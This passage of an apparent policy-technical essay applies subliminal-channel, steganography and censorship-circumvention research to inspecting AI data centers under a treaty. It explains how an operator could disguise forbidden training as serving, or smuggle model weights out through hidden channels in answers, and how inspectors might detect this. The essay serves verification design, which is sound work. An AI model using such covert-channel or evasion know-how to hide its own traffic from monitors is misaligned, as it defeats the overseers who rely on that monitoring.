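The hidden bit weakens the protection against forgery, because twice as many encrypted messages now count as genuine, so a guess succeeds once in 32,768 attempts. Simmons found that some digital signatures can hide a message without weakening this protection. They contain a number that is supposed to be random, but a sender can choose it to carry a message. In the two schemes he worked through, the hidden message could be as long as the open one.

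### Sensors on a rival's territory

The prisoners' problem describes a real difficulty with test-ban treaties. One state, the inspector, puts a sensor on the territory of another, the host. The inspector needs to know that the host has not forged the data, and the host needs to know that the sensor sends only the agreed data. The host plays the warden, and the prisoners are the sensor and the people in the inspector's country who receive its messages.

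*The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) traces the discovery of these channels to a plan that the United States considered in 1978. The plan would have let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. Each message needed a signature that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge. Simmons realised that the signature could also carry hidden information. Ten bits are enough to identify one silo in 1,000. The earliest channels could carry only a couple of bits, but by 1998 a popular type of signature could potentially hide a couple of hundred.

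According to a retelling on ScienceBlogs (2018), each silo would have held a sealed unit with sensors, a transmitter and a Soviet-built cryptographic module. The experts had approved the design before Simmons saw it. The US National Security Agency accepted that his method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the system, apparently because of its cost. A reader of the blog doubted part of the treaty background, but Simmons's summary confirms the purpose of the plan and the 1,000 silos.

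Sandia worked on such sensors for nearly two decades. *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988) proposes linking two or more authentication systems, each supplied by a different party. Each party has to trust only the system it supplied. All of them can read the data, but nobody can forge it undetected unless every party cooperates. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty*, a later Sandia paper, recommends public-key authentication. The key used to check a message cannot be used to create one, so many states can check the data without being able to forge it.

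These methods protect the data only after the sensor has produced it. The 1988 paper assumes that a suitable sensor system already exists and considers only manipulation of its data. In a data center, a meter attached to the wrong cable would send authentic but useless readings. Physically protecting the sensors is a separate task. Sandia National Laboratories' *Verification of Arms Control Treaties* mentions tamper-proof enclosures for sensors that would detect secret use of an inactive chemical-weapons site.

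The model applies to a data center twice, with the operator and the inspector exchanging the roles of warden and suspect. The operator is the warden when it worries that the inspector's tap will leak model weights. The inspector becomes the warden when he worries that the operator's machines are sending out the results of undeclared work in answers to customers. The proposed gateway device has to satisfy both wardens, and it randomises packet headers so that a sender can't choose their values to create a subliminal channel.

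### How well a message can hide

A passive warden can only examine the letters and decide whether to raise the alarm. An active warden can also alter them, and so may destroy a hidden message without knowing it exists.

For the passive case, Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, defines secure hiding as closeness between two probability distributions. (Steganography is the practice of concealing that a message exists at all.) Let *P* be the distribution of innocent messages and *Q* that of messages with something hidden in them. The hiding is *ε*-secure if

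*D*(*P*‖*Q*) = Σ *P*(*x*) log₂ [*P*(*x*) / *Q*(*x*)] ≤ *ε*.

This is the same divergence that limits an eavesdropper against padding, but measured in bits. If *ε* is 0, the warden can do no better than guess. If he must never accuse an innocent prisoner, he misses a hidden message with probability at least 2^(−*ε*). With *ε* = 0.1, for example, he misses at least 93% of hidden messages.

Neither encryption nor keeping changes small is enough to achieve this. In one of Cachin's examples, innocent messages are random bit strings with an even number of 1s. The sender encrypts a hidden bit, puts it in the first position and adjusts the last so that the number of 1s is odd. Nobody without the key can read the hidden bit, and at most two positions have changed, but a warden who counts the 1s will detect every such message.

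Recomputation can give an inspector a similar rule. If accurate records always match their re-runs exactly, one mismatch shows that a record is false, even if the traffic looked ordinary.

Cachin also warns that the definition is only as good as the description of innocent messages. If innocent messages were random bits, an encrypted message could hide among them perfectly, but no warden would let prisoners exchange random bits. A treaty likewise has to define what counts as innocent traffic in a data center. If it allows unexplained encrypted traffic between groups of chips, the contents of that traffic can be disguised almost perfectly.

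His bounds are less useful for an active warden such as the gateway. What matters there is how much hidden information survives the rewriting.

### Disguising Tor as a phone call

Many censors try to block Tor. To get past them, a user and a cooperating relay can make their traffic resemble something the censor allows, such as a Skype call. They have to imitate something popular, because a censor may hesitate to block Skype for political or economic reasons but can easily block an obscure program and all its imitations.

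The censor may watch passively or interfere. He can drop or delay packets in an existing connection, or probe a suspected relay by contacting it to see how it responds. In 2011, Chinese censors used such probes to identify new Tor relays in less than ten minutes.

*The Parrot is Dead* (Houmansadr, Brubaker and Shmatikov, 2013) examined three systems that disguise traffic by imitation. Two of them copied the packet sizes and timing of Skype calls, and both passed the tests based on those statistics. But a real call also has a separate control connection, which neither system reproduced. One system failed five of nine passive tests for recognising Skype, and the other failed seven.

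Houmansadr and colleagues then imagined improved versions that added the missing parts, including a fake control connection. A censor could still expose them by dropping a few packets, which causes a burst of activity on a real call's control connection but not on a fake one.

"The Parrot Is Dead" concludes that disguising traffic by imitating another program is fundamentally flawed. A censor needs to find only a few discrepancies, while the imitator has to reproduce every side connection, every reaction to an error and even the program's bugs. The paper also argues that partial imitation is worse than none, because recognising ordinary Tor traffic takes fairly sophisticated analysis of several connections, while a brief look at a single connection is enough to expose a poor copy of Skype.

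The experiments establish this for three systems. The broader claim depends on the censor checking much of the long list of requirements, and one who looked only at packet sizes would have been fooled. In *Research paper "The Parrot is Dead"*, a reply on a Tor mailing list, Kadianakis (2013) accepted the argument and suggested using a real browser and web server as the disguise. Houmansadr and colleagues had recommended the same approach, hiding data inside genuine Skype calls. They acknowledged that the packet sizes might still look unusual, though a censor would usually need large-scale analysis to notice.

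### Imitation in a data center

Padding makes a group of activities look alike, so it changes the lawful ones too, while imitation changes only the forbidden one. If a treaty bans padding between groups of chips, a cheating operator has to rely on imitation.

To imitate serving convincingly, an operator would need to match much more than the volume of traffic. Requests would have to rise and fall with customer demand, answers would have to come from the declared model, and energy use would have to match the number of answers. An operator that only slows its training until the traffic looks right would produce an imitation like the fake Skype calls, which had the right packet sizes but resembled real calls in little else.

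An inspector could also probe, as censors do, by opening an ordinary customer account, sending some requests and checking that the answers appear in the operator's record. If the treaty allowed it, he could briefly interrupt a link between two groups of chips. Independent copies of a model would continue to serve customers, while an ordinary training run would stall at the next exchange of gradients. A run that rarely exchanges gradients might not react to a short interruption, so this probe would miss some disguised training runs. It could also disrupt lawful work. Houmansadr and colleagues suggest that a censor could save a disruptive test for connections he already suspects, which seems sensible for an inspector too.

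Reinforcement learning and the production of synthetic training data are a more worrying case. Both are largely genuine inference, so an operator doing this work has little to fake. Traffic patterns and probes may not reveal anything wrong, and the inspector would need to know what the model's answers were used for.

*Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes using network taps. The tapped traffic could help prove, among other things, that no unreported training is taking place, even within a single rack, and that permitted models are not being put to forbidden uses. An automated process or a trusted third party would examine the traffic to keep it confidential. This goes well beyond the censorship model, in which the censor cannot demand an explanation and must either block a suspicious call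 or let it through.

The table compares the three models with a data center.

| | Website fingerprinting | Prisoners and warden | Censorship circumvention | Data center under inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the two ends | The user controls one, and the website's owner the other | The prisoners control both | The user and a cooperating relay control both | The operator controls both ends of every internal link |
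| May the observer intervene? | No | Yes, if the warden is active | Yes | As far as the treaty allows |
| Must the hider imitate something permitted? | No, pages only have to look alike | Yes, an innocent letter | Yes, a popular service | Yes, if the treaty bans padding |
| Who can trust the measurement? | The observer, who owns the equipment | Both sides, if each supplies part of the sensor system | The censor, who owns the equipment | Both sides, but only after each has checked the equipment |

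### Chips and electricity

Both older models are about messages, but the operator mainly wants to compute. A forbidden training run occupies chips and uses electricity even if every message looks innocent.

Cachin's measure can include this evidence. By a standard rule for divergences,

*D*(messages and energy) = *D*(messages) + *D*(energy, given the messages).

Perfectly disguising the messages makes the first term zero but doesn't change the second. As an invented example, suppose the inspector can use the traffic record to predict a site's daily energy use with a standard deviation of 2%, and a forbidden run adds 5%. If he raises an alarm when the excess is above 2.5%, he will be wrong about 11% of the time, whether or not the operator is cheating. If he averages ten days and the prediction errors are independent, he will be wrong less than 0.01% of the time. Averaging would not help if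 the prediction were wrong by the same amount every day. The example shows why the two kinds of evidence work better together, since the message record can supply the token count that an energy reading lacks.

Hardware also limits how useful a subliminal channel is for training. At Cankaya and colleagues' worst-case rate of 40 megabits per second for data hidden in a model's answers, sending one set of DeepSeek-R1's gradients would take about three days. Compression and less frequent exchanges would help, but the channel reaches full capacity only when all the chips are serving, which leaves none for training. A subliminal channel is therefore much more dangerous for smuggling out a finished model than for coordinating a large training run.

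### Which model to use

The prisoners-and-warden model is the right one for questions about leaks. It can help designers decide whether a tap could reveal the operator's secrets, whether answers to customers could be used to smuggle out a stolen or forbidden model, and which free choices in a message the two sides should remove. Simmons's work on treaty sensors is also relevant because it shows how two rivals can both rely on the same data.

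The censorship model is better for asking whether forbidden work could pass as permitted work when the inspector can probe. Its main lesson is that the inspector should check many aspects of the declared activity, including how it reacts to a disturbance, instead of refining a single traffic statistic. It gives much less reassurance about forbidden work that is itself inference.

Website fingerprinting remains useful when the inspector can only watch encrypted traffic. None of the three models can establish whether a site has enough spare chips and electricity for a hidden run. That requires trustworthy meters and a hardware inventory. Inspection games address whether the operator would risk cheating.
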